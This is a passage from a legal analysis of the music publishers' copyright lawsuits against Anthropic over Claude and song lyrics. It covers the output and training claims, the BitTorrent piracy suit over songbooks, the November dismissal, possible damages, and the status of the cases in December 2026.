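Judge Lee needs those categories because Bartz and Kadrey address only one of them, synthetic lyrics, and conflict on it. Neither ruling decides whether output containing copied lyrics or mash-ups is itself fair use.

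Suppose a user asks for a country song about a truck, and Claude returns 24 lines, two of which come from an existing song. The publishers could call the result an unlicensed adaptation, and Anthropic could call it a new lyric with a trivial overlap. If Lee treats it as copying, it counts as regurgitation under Chhabria's approach and helps the publishers argue that theirs is the "different case" Alsup mentioned. If she treats it as a new lyric, it matters under Chhabria's approach only as part of a flood of new lyrics that the publishers must show is harming their sales, and it doesn't matter at all under Alsup's.

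The publishers' figure for requests has the same problem, because it measures what users asked for, not what Claude wrote. If 1% of the answers contained recognisable lines from existing songs, the publishers would have about 1,200 examples of copying for ordinary users, which would be better evidence than the total. If none did, the figure is evidence only that people use Claude to write lyrics.

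The sorting could also affect damages if Lee accepts Anthropic's volition argument only for lyrics that users requested by name. The publishers have test results from direct requests for all 499 songs, but only dozens of examples from other prompts. If fifty songs remained in the output claim, for instance, the maximum damages on it would fall from about $75 million to $7.5 million.

Neither side has much reason to distinguish clearly between copied and new lyrics. Anthropic benefits if the copied lyrics look like rare failures in a system that writes new text, while the publishers benefit if both kinds look like parts of one business that replaces songwriters. Lee called Anthropic's arguments slippery, but the publishers' motion also blurs the distinction.

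### Why her remarks are a poor guide to the result

Lee's comments seemed to favour Anthropic on 21 October and the publishers on 30 October. Neither hearing is a reliable guide to the ruling. Judges often press the side they expect to support, to find out whether its argument would hold up on appeal.

A judge's remarks sometimes match the later ruling. At the *Bartz* hearing in May 2025, Alsup said he was inclined to find that Anthropic had violated copyright by making the first pirated copies but that its later uses were fair. He added, "Sometimes I say that and change my mind," according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025). He ruled along those lines a month later. In *Ross*, however, Judge Bibas departed even from his own written decision, which had left market harm to a jury.

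When Lee refused the preliminary injunction in March 2025, she wrote that it was "an open question" whether training on copyrighted material is infringement or fair use, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Prohibit Anthropic From Using Lyrics To Train AI*.

### How Bartz led to a second lawsuit

The publishers' BitTorrent suit grew out of *Bartz*. In August 2025 they asked to add piracy claims to their first case, saying they had learned from Alsup's rulings that Anthropic had used BitTorrent. The court refused on 8 October, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026).

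In September, a magistrate judge had already ordered Anthropic to give the publishers the text and metadata of its datasets from LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, along with the unredacted briefs from *Bartz*, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026).

The music publishers filed the new suit on 28 January 2026 against Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). Pirate libraries contain songs in the form of printed music, and Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive* describes the suit as being over sheet music and songbooks.

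The publishers want more than $3 billion. Damages for 20,000 works would reach $3 billion at the statutory maximum of $150,000 each, but $60 million at the $3,000 a book that Anthropic paid to settle *Bartz*. The suit also goes beyond the piracy claim. In its March request to pause the suit, Anthropic complained that the publishers were repeating the "same infringement theories" as in their first case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026).

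### The dismissal of 4 November

On 4 November Judge Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but said the publishers could amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The rest of the suit probably continues even if the publishers don't amend, because the motions set for that day challenged only parts of the complaint, and a judge ordinarily rules only on the claims a motion challenges.

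Anthropic had asked Judge Lee in August to dismiss the claims that Claude outputs the publishers' lyrics and that the company removed copyright information from them. It was also contesting the claims over torrenting and training but had not moved to dismiss them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Those claims, which include the one most closely connected to *Bartz*, should therefore still be pending.

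The publishers alleged that Claude still reproduces their lyrics. Anthropic mainly argued that the complaint covered roughly 21,000 works without giving "even a single example" of an infringing output. It wanted Lee to dismiss the output claim for good because the publishers had already had years to find an example.

In the first suit, by contrast, the publishers' investigators reported getting all 499 lyrics from Claude. Anthropic has since promised the court to maintain its guardrails. If the publishers cannot find current examples, that would suggest the guardrails now work. This would help Anthropic defend its newer models, but it would not change what older models did.

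Anthropic argued that the law prohibits removing copyright information only from a complete work. It said the complete works here are musical compositions, words and music together, and that the publishers never alleged Anthropic had possessed those. This argument fits poorly with a suit about sheet music, which normally contains both.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Doe v. GitHub* also helps Anthropic on this claim and, unlike *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, binds Lee. On 16 September 2026, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of similar claims about an AI coding model. Anthropic told Lee about the decision the next day in the first suit, where the publishers also make a copyright information claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

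Amodei asked the court to dismiss only the claim that he had directly infringed copyright by torrenting. His lawyers said the complaint described copying by other people for nearly 200 paragraphs but gave no facts showing that he had copied anything himself. He did not challenge a separate claim of contributory infringement.

### Why Alsup's piracy ruling matters more in the BitTorrent suit

In the BitTorrent suit, unlike the first, the publishers accuse Anthropic of taking their songs from the kind of pirate source Alsup considered. If Lee followed Alsup, Anthropic could win on training and still owe damages for downloading and keeping songbooks. The publishers would not have to prove that Claude recited a lyric or that synthetic lyrics had cost them money, because Alsup treated each pirated copy as a replacement for one Anthropic could have bought.

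Anthropic would do better under *Kadrey*, in which Chhabria excused Meta's downloads because they served training. But that argument is difficult for Anthropic to make, because it kept books it had decided not to train on again and stated in the *Bartz* settlement that none of its commercially released models had trained on its LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror files. That statement helps Anthropic show that its products do not depend on piracy, but makes it harder to argue that its downloads had the same purpose as Meta's.

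Courts sometimes prevent a company from reopening a question it lost in an earlier case. The publishers would probably struggle to use that rule here, because it generally requires a final decision on the question and *Bartz* settled before trial. Anthropic can therefore argue the point again, and Lee can decide whether Alsup or Chhabria was right about pirated copies.

### The state of the cases in December 2026

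| Lawsuit | Filed | Works | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers' first suit | October 2023 | 499 | Summary judgment motions await a ruling |
| Publishers' BitTorrent suit | January 2026 | More than 20,000 | Some claims dismissed, with permission to amend |
| BMG's suit | March 2026 | 493 | Hearing on partial dismissal set for 24 February 2027 |

BMG has since amended its complaint. Anthropic responded on 13 October by asking Judge Lee to dismiss the copyright information claim and the part of the infringement claim that concerns outputs from newer Claude models, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). Dismissal would leave the claims over training and the outputs of older models. Lee will hear the motion one day before Chhabria hears argument on file sharing in *Kadrey*.
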